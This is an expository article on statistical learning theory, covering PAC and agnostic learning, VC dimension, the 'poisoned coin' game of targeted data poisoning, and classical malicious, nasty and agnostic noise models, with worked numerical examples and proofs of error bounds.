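# The Poisoned Coin Problem and the Theory of Learning from Corrupted Examples

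## Learning from examples when no rule is perfect

The poisoned coin problem belongs to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how well a procedure can predict after a limited number of examples. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) introduced the problem, in which a learner must predict one toss of a coin from earlier tosses, a few of which an adversary has altered. Even without the adversary, no rule predicts every toss. Learning theory describes precisely how close a learner can come to the best imperfect rule, and the results on poisoning use this as their baseline.

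### Examples, rules and error

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a point and y is its label, either 0 or 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a medical scan x, whose label y is 1 if the scan shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not. An unknown probability distribution D over such pairs generates the examples. A training sample is n independent draws from D.

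A prediction rule, also called a hypothesis, is a function h that gives a label to every point. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution:

L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

A learner is a procedure that takes a training sample and returns a prediction rule. Its performance is measured against a hypothesis class H, a set of rules fixed in advance, such as all neural networks of one architecture. A proper learner always returns a rule from H, while an improper one may return one outside it.

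The error is measured on the same distribution D that produced the training sample, so a rule with low error may do poorly on examples from a different distribution. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates this with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, a lesson that may be useless in a rain forest.

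The usual criterion for successful learning is called probably approximately correct (PAC) and goes back to Valiant (1984), *A Theory of the Learnable*. In its modern form, a learner meets the criterion for a class H if, for every distribution over the points and every true labelling rule in H, a large enough sample leads it to a rule with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. The criterion allows some error because a finite sample can miss rare cases, and some chance of failure because a sample is occasionally too unrepresentative for any learner to use. Valiant used a single number h for both purposes (error at most 1/h, with probability at least 1 − 1/h) and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. The original criterion also required the learner to run in polynomial time. That requirement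 is not needed yet, because the results on the coin concern how much information a sample holds, regardless of computing power.

The concept of a man of "medium build", from Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues' *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, illustrates the criterion. They define it as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", which forms a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner does not know the rectangle's sides. It receives the weights and heights of randomly chosen men, each correctly labeled as medium build or not, and returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples.

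That rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the margin between the two. We can mark off four strips inside the true rectangle, one along each side, each wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample has a point in every strip, the margin lies within the strips and the error is at most ε. A given strip stays empty through n draws with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^n, which is below e^(−εn/4). The chance that any of the four stays empty is at most 4e^(−εn/4), which is at most δ once n reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). A sample of 351 men is enough for ε = δ = 0.05, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.

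### When the best rule still errs

The argument assumed that a perfect rectangle exists. Learning theorists call this the realizable setting, in which some rule in H makes no errors on D. This is a strong assumption about real data, and Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) set out to weaken it in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*. They observed that practitioners usually assume little or nothing about where the labels come from, and search a limited set of rules for the best approximation. They named the corresponding theory "agnostic", from the root meaning "not known". As they acknowledge, the general model was largely David Haussler's, from 1992. Haussler had studied how many examples such learning needs, and they turned to how much computation it needs.

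In the agnostic setting D may be any distribution over pairs (x, y), and zero error may be out of reach. The target has to move accordingly. Write OPT for the error of the best rule in H:

OPT = min L(h) over all h in H.

The excess error of a learner is its error minus OPT. The agnostic version of the PAC criterion asks for excess error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (Once an adversary is present, the error in this difference is the learner's error under attack, while OPT still refers to the clean distribution.)

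OPT can be positive because the true labelling rule exists but is too complicated for H, as when no rectangle quite fits. It can also be positive because the labels themselves are random, so that the same x sometimes carries a 0 and sometimes a 1. Ben-David and colleagues study agnostic learning with random labels excluded, and find that plain memorization then becomes useful: a learner that has met a point once knows its label for good. Nothing of the kind helps with a coin. Every toss is the same point, and past tosses do not fix the next one. The narrower model that Kearns and colleagues call "agnostic PAC" would not even admit the coin, since it keeps a fixed labelling function and only drops the requirement that the function belong to H. The coin needs the general version, with an arbitrary joint distribution. (A later line of work treats the mismatch between labels and class as a form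 of corruption in its own right, under the name agnostic noise.)

### VC dimension and the clean rates

Learning a richer class of rules takes more examples. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d, measures richness here. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

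Blumer and colleagues use the example of rules on the real line that answer 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. An interval can cover both of two given points, neither, or either one alone, so all four labellings occur. With three points, no interval covers the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension d is 2. For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, as in the medium-build example, d = 4. A finite class with m rules has d at most log₂ m, because shattering d points takes 2^d different rules. Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable in the distribution-free sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

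The same number governs how fast the error falls. With the best available learner and the least favourable distribution, the error after n examples is of order

- d/n in the realizable setting;
- OPT + √(d/n) in the agnostic setting.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the corresponding sample sizes, up to constant factors, as (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. Halving the error therefore takes twice the data in the realizable setting, but halving the excess error takes four times the data in the agnostic one.

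The two rates are ends of a single scale. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose excess error, leaving out the terms in δ, is at most a constant times

√(OPT · d/n) + d/n,

which matches the known lower bound at every value of OPT. Setting OPT = 0 leaves d/n, and for OPT well above zero the square root dominates. Their constant runs to hundreds of millions, so the formula fixes how the excess error scales and says very little about its size for a sample anyone would actually collect.

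The obvious learner in either setting is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns the rule in H with the fewest errors on the training sample and is therefore proper. In the agnostic setting, it achieves the √(d/n) rate. In the realizable setting, the classical guarantee of Blumer and colleagues for rules that fit the sample perfectly needs about (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples. This is a factor of log(1/ε) more than the optimum, and the learners that remove this factor in general are improper. Hanneke (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, found a similar gap between these two settings. When the error bound depends on OPT, ERM and every other proper learner fall short of the best possible bound by a factor of order √ln(1/OPT). At OPT = 0.01, that square root is only about 2. For a coin that is close to fair, OPT is close to one half and the gap disappears.

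### The coin without an adversary

Predicting a coin toss is the smallest learning problem that leaves anything to decide. The coin lands heads, written 1, with unknown probability p. In the terms above, there is a single point x, and its label is the outcome of a toss. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes the matching hypothesis class, which consists of one rule that always predicts 1 and another that always predicts 0. Together they label x in both possible ways, so d = 1.

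"Always 1" errs with probability 1 − p and "always 0" errs with probability p, so OPT = min(p, 1 − p). Even a learner who knew p could do no better. A learner who imitates the coin by predicting heads with probability p does worse. It errs with probability 2p(1 − p), which for p = 0.6 is 0.48, compared with the optimal 0.40.

The learner does not know p, but it has n past tosses. ERM here means predicting whichever side came up more often, a majority vote. Suppose p is above one half, n is odd so that there are no ties, and w is the probability that tails nevertheless win the vote. With probability 1 − w the learner picks the better rule, and with probability w the worse one, so its error is

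(1 − w)(1 − p) + w·p = (1 − p) + w(2p − 1).

The excess error is therefore w·|2p − 1|, the chance of a wrong majority times the extra error from following it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance that an average falls far from its mean, w is at most e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²). For any fixed p other than 1/2, this bound goes to zero as n grows, so the error of majority vote approaches min(p, 1 − p). At p = 1/2, both rules err half the time, so the excess error is zero.

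For p = 0.6, where OPT = 0.4, the numbers are as follows.

| Past tosses | Chance of a wrong majority | Error of majority vote | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.470 | 0.070 |
| 11 | 0.247 | 0.449 | 0.049 |
| 101 | 0.021 | 0.404 | 0.004 |

With 1,001 tosses the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a hundred million.

So for this particular coin the excess error falls much faster than 1/√n. The slow rate comes from coins whose bias is hard to detect at the given sample size. The number of heads in n tosses of a nearly fair coin typically differs from its mean by about √n/2. If p = 1/2 + γ, the mean is γn above n/2, and this offset exceeds the typical deviation only when n is greater than roughly 1/(4γ²). When γ is near 1/√n, the tosses don't reliably show which side the coin favors, and a wrong guess adds 2γ to the error rate, which is of order 1/√n. The expected excess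 error is smaller when γ is much larger, because the majority is rarely wrong, and when γ is much smaller, because a wrong guess adds little error.

Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, showed that the worst-case expected excess error of majority vote approaches 0.17/√n for one coin and 0.17·√(d/n) for a class of VC dimension d. With 101 tosses, the worst coin has p of about 0.537. The majority is then wrong 23 percent of the time, and the excess error is about 0.017, four times its value at p = 0.6. No learner, even one that makes random choices, can improve on the constant 0.17 asymptotically. Kontorovich and Pinelis found that randomness can help on clean data only by breaking ties. That gain becomes negligible as n grows, so a deterministic majority vote is close to optimal on a clean coin.

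### What corruption takes away

All of this assumes that the n tosses came from the coin. Suppose instead that an adversary may alter up to a fraction η of the training sample, where η is the corruption budget. With η = 0.1 and 101 tosses, the adversary may change ten. A coin with p = 0.6 typically gives about 60 heads and 41 tails, and turning ten of the heads into tails leaves 50 heads and 51 tails, so majority vote predicts tails. On clean data, the majority is wrong for this coin in about one sample in fifty. More tosses do not restore this reliability, because the number the adversary may change grows in proportion to the sample.

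The agnostic setting was meant to assume as little as possible, but it does not protect against corruption. It drops every assumption about the labels but still assumes that the examples are independent, and Kearns and colleagues stated explicitly that they made no attempt to remove that assumption. Corruption violates it. The clean sample is n independent draws from the distribution that will also supply the test example, but the altered sample, as Hanneke and colleagues point out, is not. If the adversary also knows the test example before choosing what to alter, the training data then depend on that example too. Chornomaz and colleagues identify this loss of independence between training data and test example as what puts such attacks outside the PAC model.

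## The poisoned coin problem

The poisoned coin problem turns this dependence into a game between a learner and an adversary, in which the number of tosses n and the corruption budget η are fixed.

1. The adversary picks p, the coin's probability of heads. The learner does not know p.
2. The coin lands n + 1 times, independently. The first n tosses form the training sample, and the last one is the target.
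3. The adversary looks at all n + 1 outcomes and alters at most ηn of the training tosses. The target stays as it fell.
4. The learner receives the altered sample and predicts the target.
5. The learner wins if the prediction is right.

The learner's error is the probability of losing, and OPT is still min(p, 1 − p).

Hanneke and colleagues set out these rules in Appendix E of their 2022 paper, as part of a proof about deterministic learners, and called them "the coin game". Chornomaz and colleagues gave the game its present name at NeurIPS 2025 and used it to work out the loss that randomized learners cannot avoid. Both groups chose the coin because every larger problem contains it. Any class with at least two hypotheses has a point x on which two of them disagree. If the distribution produces only x, predicting its label is the same as predicting a coin, so an adversary who defeats a learner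 on the coin also defeats it on that class.

The adversary picks p knowing how the learner works. Otherwise, a learner could do well by ignoring the sample and always predicting heads, since no poisoning can change that prediction. Against this learner, the adversary picks p = 0, and the learner loses every time. The adversary must choose p before the tosses, and no one can alter the target, which lands heads with probability p whatever happens to the sample.

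### The attack on majority vote

With n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the adversary may alter 500 tosses. If p = 0.53, a clean sample has about 5,300 heads, give or take 50. Without an attack, majority vote predicts heads and errs only when the target is tails, so its error rate equals OPT, 0.47, to many decimal places.

The adversary looks at the target before deciding whether to change the sample. If the target is tails (probability 0.47), majority vote already predicts heads, so the adversary leaves the sample alone. If the target is heads (probability 0.53), the adversary turns about 300 heads into tails, just enough to make tails the majority, and majority vote predicts tails. The prediction is wrong in both cases. The attack fails only when the target is heads and the sample has at least 5,500 heads, too many for 500 changes to overturn, which happens in fewer than one game in 10,000. The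 error is therefore close to 1, and the excess error is about 0.53.

Predicting against the majority doesn't help a learner who expects this, because the adversary can reverse the plan. It leaves the sample alone when the target is heads and makes tails the majority when the target is tails. A learner who predicts this way also loses every game at p = 1, even without poisoning.

Checking the sample for signs of tampering would not help either. Hanneke and colleagues describe a way to make tosses of one coin look exactly like tosses of another. To make the 0.53 coin look like a 0.49 coin, the adversary changes each head to a tail independently with probability 0.04/0.53, or about 7.5 percent. Each toss in the altered sample is then heads with probability 0.49, independently of the others. No statistical test can distinguish this sample from an honest sample of a 0.49 coin, for which tails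 would be the right prediction. The adversary needs about 400 changes, well within the budget, and the majority vote predicts tails in 98 percent of such samples.

For other values of p, what matters is how far p lies from one half. Reversing the majority takes about |p − 1/2|·n changes, so in a large sample the attack succeeds almost always when |p − 1/2| is below η and almost never when it is above. The worst coins for majority vote lie just inside this limit. There OPT is about 1/2 − η and the error is near 1, which makes the excess about 1/2 + η. (Every deterministic learner has a coin on which it does about this badly, as a later section proves.)

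### When the adversary does not know the target

Suppose now that the adversary sees p and the whole training sample but not the target. The rest of the game stays the same. Whatever this adversary does, the prediction is independent of the target. If the learner ends up predicting heads with probability r, the error is

r(1 − p) + (1 − r)p,

which always lies between min(p, 1 − p) and max(p, 1 − p). For p = 0.53 it cannot exceed 0.53, even if the adversary may rewrite all 10,000 tosses. An adversary who knows the target pushes the error to nearly 1 by altering 3 percent of them.

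The damage is smaller still when the budget is small. Altering a fraction η of the tosses moves the observed fraction of heads by at most η. Leaving aside sampling error, which is of order 1/√n, the wrong side can win the vote only if |p − 1/2| is at most η. Predicting the wrong side gives an excess error of 2|p − 1/2|, as in the clean case, so the excess error of majority vote is at most about 2η.

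The factor of 2 arises because each altered toss lowers one side's count by one and raises the other's by one, which changes the gap between them by two. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) obtain the same factor for ERM in the realizable setting by counting errors. The true rule makes at most ηn errors on the altered sample, so the rule that ERM picks makes at most ηn there too. These errors may all fall on genuine examples, and the rule may also be wrong on the ηn examples that the adversary removed, for a total of at most 2ηn errors on the clean sample.

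A learner who predicts at random when the vote is close can halve this loss. Let f be the fraction of heads in the altered sample. The learner predicts tails if f is below 1/2 − η and heads if f is above 1/2 + η. In between, it predicts heads with probability

1/2 + (f − 1/2)/(2η),

which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Now let p = 1/2 + γ, with γ between 0 and 2η. The adversary does the most harm by lowering f to p − η, and the learner then predicts tails with probability 1 − γ/(2η). Predicting tails costs 2γ, so the excess error is

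2γ(1 − γ/(2η)) = η − (γ − η)²/η,

which is never more than η. When γ is larger than 2η the learner always predicts heads and loses nothing, and coins that favor tails behave symmetrically. At p = 0.53 and η = 0.05, the random rule errs with probability 0.512 under attack, against 0.53 for majority vote.

No learner can guarantee an excess error below η. Consider two coins, one with p = 1/2 + η and the other with p = 1/2 − η. The adversary can make either look like a fair coin, so the learner predicts heads with the same probability r in both cases. Its excess error is 2η(1 − r) on the first coin and 2ηr on the second. These add up to 2η, so at least one is η or more.

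Blanc (2026) describes this argument in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, using two rules that disagree on a single point of probability 2η. The adversary relabels half of that point's occurrences, so that its labels look like fair coin tosses whichever rule is true. A deterministic predictor must choose one label there and can have error 2η, while a random one can keep its expected error to η. Blanc proves that error η is achievable for every class of finite VC dimension when the adversary alters only labels. This result is the closest general counterpart of the coin with an unknown target, although Blanc assumes that clean labels follow a fixed rule, which the coin's do not.

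The following table gives the error of majority vote for n = 10,000 and η = 0.05.

| p | No attack (equal to OPT) | Attack, target unknown | Attack, target known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.53 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 1.000 |
| 0.54 | 0.460 | 0.538 | 0.988 |
| 0.56 | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.452 |
| 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Both attacks use the same budget, and at p = 0.53 both reverse the majority by altering about 300 tosses. The figures differ (0.530 and 1.000) because the adversary who knows the target reverses the majority only when it would have been right.

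### Does it matter that the adversary sees the sample?

In the full game, the adversary also has the advantage of seeing the training tosses before altering them. Chornomaz and colleagues define an oblivious adversary that lacks this advantage. It learns the target and then replaces p with some p′ within η of p, and the learner's sample comes from the new coin. Against majority vote at p = 0.53, this adversary sets p′ = 0.48 when the target is heads and leaves p alone when it is tails. The learner again loses nearly every game. If the oblivious adversary does not know the target either, its best option is to set p′ = 0.48 every time, which gives an error of 0.53. Seeing the sample therefore adds almost nothing to either attack against majority vote on this coin.

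Some learners do worse against an adversary who sees the sample than against an oblivious one. An example is a learner that copies the first toss as its prediction. An adversary who sees the sample can control the prediction by altering only that toss. At p = 0.9, always forcing tails raises the error to 0.9, even with the target unknown. An oblivious adversary can lower the chance of heads on the first toss by only η.

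Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that random subsampling removes this weakness in general. If a procedure works on n examples against an oblivious adversary, then running it on n examples drawn at random from a larger sample works nearly as well against an adversary who sees that larger sample. For a coin, their theorem requires a larger sample of order n⁴/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed difference in performance, which is large but polynomial. They conclude that keeping a dataset private does not make learning much more robust. It is more useful to keep the target secret.

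The random rule that was optimal when the adversary did not know the target fails when the adversary does. At p = 1/2 and η = 0.05, the adversary lowers the fraction of heads to 0.45 when the target is heads, which makes the rule predict tails with certainty, and raises it to 0.55 when the target is tails, which makes the rule predict heads. The error is again about 1, because the rule's probability of predicting heads rises from 0 to 1 over a range that the adversary can cross. Spreading this rise over a width of order √η reduces the loss to order √η, which a later section shows to be nearly the best possible.

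### Extreme coins, small budgets and random predictions

When p is near 0 or 1, a small budget doesn't help the adversary against majority vote. At p = 0.99, a sample of 10,000 has about 9,900 heads, and changing 500 still leaves a large majority of heads, so the error stays at OPT, which is 0.01. If p is exactly 0 or 1, one of the two constant rules is perfect and the coin falls in the realizable setting. Majority vote then makes no errors for any η below one half, so the coin problem is difficult only when OPT is positive. Hanneke and colleagues prove that in the realizable setting a targeted adversary can usually force an error proportional to ηd. Their theorem doesn't cover the coin, because it requires two rules that agree on one point and disagree on another, and the coin has only one point.

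If the budget ηn is below 1, the adversary cannot alter any tosses, and the game reduces to the clean coin. The theorems on the coin therefore assume n ≥ 1/η. Just above that threshold the attack is still weak, because one altered toss matters only when a single toss decides the vote. The next table shows majority vote on a fair coin (OPT = 0.5) with η = 0.01.

| Training tosses | Tosses the adversary may alter | Error of majority vote |
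|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.579 |
| 1,001 | 10 | 0.736 |
| 10,001 | 100 | 0.977 |
| 100,001 | 1,000 | 1.000 |

More data makes the learner worse. On a fair coin, the margin between heads and tails grows like √n, while the number of flips the adversary can corrupt grows like n, so that number exceeds the margin once n is well above 1/η².

The rules require a definite prediction, so scoring a randomized learner takes one more convention. If the learner predicts heads with probability r, it loses with probability 1 − r when the target is heads and r when the target is tails. Chornomaz and colleagues use private randomness, meaning that the adversary knows these probabilities but not the outcome when it chooses the altered sample. They average the loss over the learner's random bits after that choice.

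A learner that copies one training toss, chosen at random, shows what the convention allows. The chosen toss is one that the adversary altered with probability at most η. On a large sample, the error is therefore at most

2p(1 − p) + η.

The first term is the error of imitating the coin on clean data, and poisoning adds only η. The excess error is largest at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, where it is 1/8 + η. With η = 0.05 this is 0.175, compared with about 0.55 for majority vote on its worst coin. Copying a random toss is a poor way to learn, since the 1/8 remains however small η is, but it does better in the worst case than any deterministic learner can on a large sample.

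With public randomness, the adversary sees the random bits before altering the sample. The copying learner then fails, because the adversary knows which toss it will copy and needs to alter only that one. A safer learner achieves the same probabilities by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicting heads if u is at most f, the fraction of heads in the sample. Seeing u does not help the adversary much, because the best attack is the same as when u is hidden. The adversary lowers f as far as the budget allows when the target is heads and raises it when the target is tails. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a similar construction works for every randomized learner, so the best achievable excess error is the same whether the random bits are hidden or visible.

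## Malicious, nasty and agnostic noise

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic work on poisoned data, which began in 1985, considered only adversaries who try to raise a learner's overall error. Researchers did not study adversaries who know the test example until later. The coin problem's rules for altering the sample come from the classic work, as does the basic method of proving that no learner can do better than a given error.

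The older models mostly assume that a target rule in the hypothesis class labels every clean example correctly. Noise then enters the training sample. The learner's error is the probability that its prediction on a fresh point differs from the target rule's label.

### Random classification noise

The mildest model has no adversary. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) supposed that each example's label is flipped independently with probability η. They gave the example of a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by searching travelers' luggage. The official occasionally overlooks a smuggler's stash, or blames an ordinary traveler for contraband that someone else hid in the luggage.

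ERM copes with this noise at any rate below one half. A rule with true error e disagrees with a training label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total probability is

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

The target rule has e = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and every rule with a positive error disagrees with more. With η = 0.1, the target disagrees with 10 percent of the labels and a rule with error 0.05 disagrees with 14 percent, so a learner can tell them apart with a large enough sample. At η = 0.45, the gap between the two rules is an eighth as wide. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the learner needs about 64 times as many examples. At η = 1/2, the labels are fair coin tosses and carry no information.

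When the noise rate is below one half, more data always helps, and the error goes to zero. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of noise "benign" because it affects every example in the same way. An adversary can treat some examples differently from others, and then the error no longer goes to zero.

### Malicious noise

Leslie Valiant proposed the first adversarial model in 1985, a year after the PAC criterion. With probability η, an adversary supplies the example, choosing any label and any point, even one the clean distribution never produces. Otherwise, the learner receives a clean example. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993; extended abstract 1988), Kearns and Li worked out how much of this noise a learner can tolerate. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target rule, the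 distribution and the learner's internal state, but not future clean examples. They had in mind faulty teachers and failing hardware, where errors may be rare but can take any form.

Kearns and Li proved their limit using what they called the method of induced distributions. It gives each of two target rules its own clean distribution and adversary, chosen so that the corrupted examples follow exactly the same distribution in both cases. The learner therefore cannot determine which rule is the target, however many examples it receives.

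Two points are enough to show how this works. Suppose that the rules f₀ and f₁ agree on a point a and disagree on a point b. The clean distribution gives b the weight η/(1 − η) and gives a the rest. Whenever the adversary has a turn, it submits b with the wrong label. Clean examples of b arrive at the rate

(1 − η) · η/(1 − η) = η,

and the adversary's examples arrive at the rate η as well. The labels at b are therefore fair coin tosses whichever rule is the target. A deterministic rule has to commit to one label at b, and that label is wrong for one of the two targets, which gives an error of η/(1 − η).

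At η = 0.1, the heavy point b has weight 1/9. A training sample of 1,000 contains about 800 examples of a, 100 of b with the right label and 100 with the wrong one. The error is 0.111, and increasing the sample to a million examples would not reduce it.

The original proof needs four points, because Kearns and Li's learner can ask separately for positive and negative examples. They also stated the result as a limit on the noise rate. A learner that must reach error ε cannot tolerate a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, so for 90 percent accuracy the rate must stay below 9.1 percent. This supported Valiant's suspicion that learning is feasible only when errors are rare. The limit does not hold for rules that predict at random, although Kearns and Li remarked that their results also cover such rules. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a learner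 that predicts at random and tolerates slightly more noise than the limit allows.

The same method gives a much lower limit on the noise rate for a learner that sees only positive examples. Take t points and t rules, where each rule rejects a different one of the points and accepts all the others, and let every rule also accept one further point that carries most of the weight. The point that the target rejects never occurs among clean positive examples, so the adversary supplies it. If the clean distribution gives each of the other t − 1 points weight ε/(t − 1), a noise rate just below ε/(t − 1) makes all t points equally common, and the learner cannot tell which one to reject. For rules that require some combination of n yes-or-no attributes to hold, Kearns and Li obtained a limit of ε/(n − 1). With 101 attributes and ε = 0.1, the learner cannot tolerate one bad example in a thousand. They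 noted that the argument also works for random classification noise, which is therefore benign only for a learner that sees both positive and negative examples.

When the learner sees both kinds, ERM matches the bound η/(1 − η). In a sample of 1,000 with η = 0.1, the target rule makes at most about 100 errors, all on the adversary's examples. A rule with true error e makes about 900e errors on the clean examples. Even if that rule agrees with all of the adversary's examples, ERM can choose it over the target only if 900e is at most 100, so e is at most 1/9. For a class of finite VC dimension, a large enough sample makes these counts accurate for all rules at once. Kearns and Li's general guarantee was looser. They showed that, for finite classes, a rule that nearly minimizes disagreements has error below ε when η is below ε/4, which at η = 0.1 guarantees only that the error is below about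 0.4.

Learning takes many more examples as the noise rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples when the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) − Δ. The two-point example explains the first term. If the weight of b stays at 1/9 and η falls from 0.1 to 0.09, the labels at b are right 52.9 percent of the time, so finding the correct label is like working out which side a nearly fair coin favors. Leaving out constants, ε/Δ² is about 1,100 examples at η = 0.09 and about 110,000 at η = 0.099.

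### Nasty noise

A malicious adversary can add bad evidence but cannot remove good evidence, because chance decides which examples it controls. Kearns and Li observed that their results would also hold against a stronger adversary, one that can modify a fixed fraction of the whole sample in any way. Their example was transmission equipment that fails repeatedly for a short time and produces a burst of errors.

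Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) made this adversary into a separate model in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. The model, first published in 1999, works in three steps.

1. The clean distribution produces n examples, all with correct labels.
2. The adversary, who knows the target rule, the distribution and the learner, looks at all n examples and replaces some of them with whatever it likes.
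3. The learner receives the resulting n examples.

The number of replacements follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and η, so for n = 10,000 and η = 0.1 it is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. Many later papers fix the number at ηn instead, as the coin problem does. The adversary in the coin problem has the power of a nasty adversary and also knows the target toss.

Bshouty and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee an error below 2η for any nontrivial class. Their argument is the one that Blanc later used to compare deterministic and random predictions: at one disputed point b, of weight 2η, the adversary flips each label with probability one half. Any given example is both b and flipped with probability 2η · 1/2 = η, independently of the rest, so the number of flips has exactly the binomial distribution that the model allows. (With a fixed budget of ηn the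 adversary would sometimes run short, by an amount of order √n.)

The following table compares the attacks on a sample of 1,000 with η = 0.1. The first row shows how random classification noise affects a point of weight 0.2.

| Noise | Clean weight of b | Examples of a | b, right label | b, wrong label | Worst error of a deterministic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | 0.200 | 800 | 180 | 20 | 0 in the limit |
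| Malicious | 0.111 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0.111 |
| Nasty | 0.200 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0.200 |

The malicious and nasty adversaries leave the learner with the same sample, but the errors differ because the point b is more common in the clean distribution in the nasty case. A malicious adversary with 100 bad examples could not outnumber the roughly 180 clean examples of a point of weight 0.2.

Blanc and colleagues found a general relation between the two models. If a learner that works for every distribution reaches error ε under malicious noise, a modified version reaches about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. With ε = η/(1 − η), this equals 2η, or 0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 = 0.2 in the example. The formula comes from treating a replacement as a deletion followed by an insertion. Deleting a fraction η of the clean distribution leaves a slightly different distribution, and the inserted examples act as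 malicious noise on it. The learner errs with probability at most ε on the part that remains, which has weight 1 − η, and may be wrong on everything deleted. This reasoning fails for a learner designed for one known distribution, because the deletions change that distribution. For efficient learners of this type, nasty noise can be far more damaging than malicious noise.

ERM matches the 2η bound, by the error count that Klivans and colleagues gave for the realizable setting. Bshouty and colleagues showed that any class of finite VC dimension can reach an error slightly above 2η with a polynomial number of examples. However, nasty noise undermines a common way to make a learner more reliable, which is to generate several rules and test them on held-back examples. Blanc and colleagues point out that the rules may not be independent of those examples, since the adversary saw and altered all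 the data together. Reliable selection is still possible, but it takes a more delicate procedure.

### Labels, attributes and Sloan's types

The attack behind the 2η bound changes only labels, so the bound also holds for nasty classification noise. In this restricted version of the model, introduced by Bshouty and colleagues, the adversary may flip labels but cannot change the points. Nasty noise and nasty classification noise are identical for the coin, which has only one point.

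Noise can also damage the description of an example and leave its label intact. Robert Sloan was among the first to try to classify the different kinds of noise, in a paper of 1988 and again in *Four types of noise in data for PAC learning* (1995). In *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (1992), he withdrew the 1988 paper's claim of an efficient algorithm for malicious noise in the attributes and left open whether one exists.

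*The Difficulty of Random Attribute Noise* (Goldman and Sloan, 1991) shows that random noise is nearly as harmful as malicious noise when each attribute has its own flip probability, even though the flips are independent. If every attribute instead flips with the same probability, a learner can still find a rule that requires certain attributes to hold, at any noise rate below one half.

Suppose one of two attributes always equals the label, and the two attributes differ with probability η in clean data. If attribute 1 is the target, the noise flips attribute 1 with probability η and leaves attribute 2 unchanged. If attribute 2 is the target, the noise does the opposite. In both cases, each attribute the learner sees differs from the label with probability η, independently of the other, so the learner cannot tell which is the target. If the noise flipped both attributes at the same rate,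 the target attribute would match the label more often than the other. Random noise is harmful here because an adversary could choose its rates, and the proof again uses two rules that produce identical corrupted data.

### Two meanings of "agnostic"

In the agnostic setting described earlier, the benchmark is the best rule in the class. "Agnostic" also describes a kind of noise, in which the class contains a target rule but the labels come from another function g, possibly random, that differs from the target with probability at most η. The goal is to recover the target.

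Blanc points out that these uses lead to two different measures of error. ERM achieves an error of about η against the noisy labels g, and no learner can guarantee less. The lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee against the target is 2η.

The two-point example with η = 0.1 shows how far the measures can diverge. Let f₀ be the target, let b have weight 0.2, and let g label b by a fair coin toss. The two rules then have the following errors.

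| Rule | Error against the noisy labels | Excess over OPT | Error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both rules are optimal by the benchmark because each achieves OPT, which is 0.1 on the noisy distribution. However, only one of them is the target. Both would get the same score on a test set with the same noise, so anyone who trains and tests on labels from one unreliable source could not distinguish them. In general, a rule that differs from g with probability at most η can differ from the target with probability at most 2η, because wherever it disagrees with the target, either it disagrees with g or g disagrees with the target.

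Random classification noise at rate 0.1 also fits the definition of agnostic noise, yet it lets a learner recover the target completely because the wrong labels are a minority everywhere. When the same amount of noise is concentrated on a fifth of the distribution, wrong labels are as common there as correct ones.

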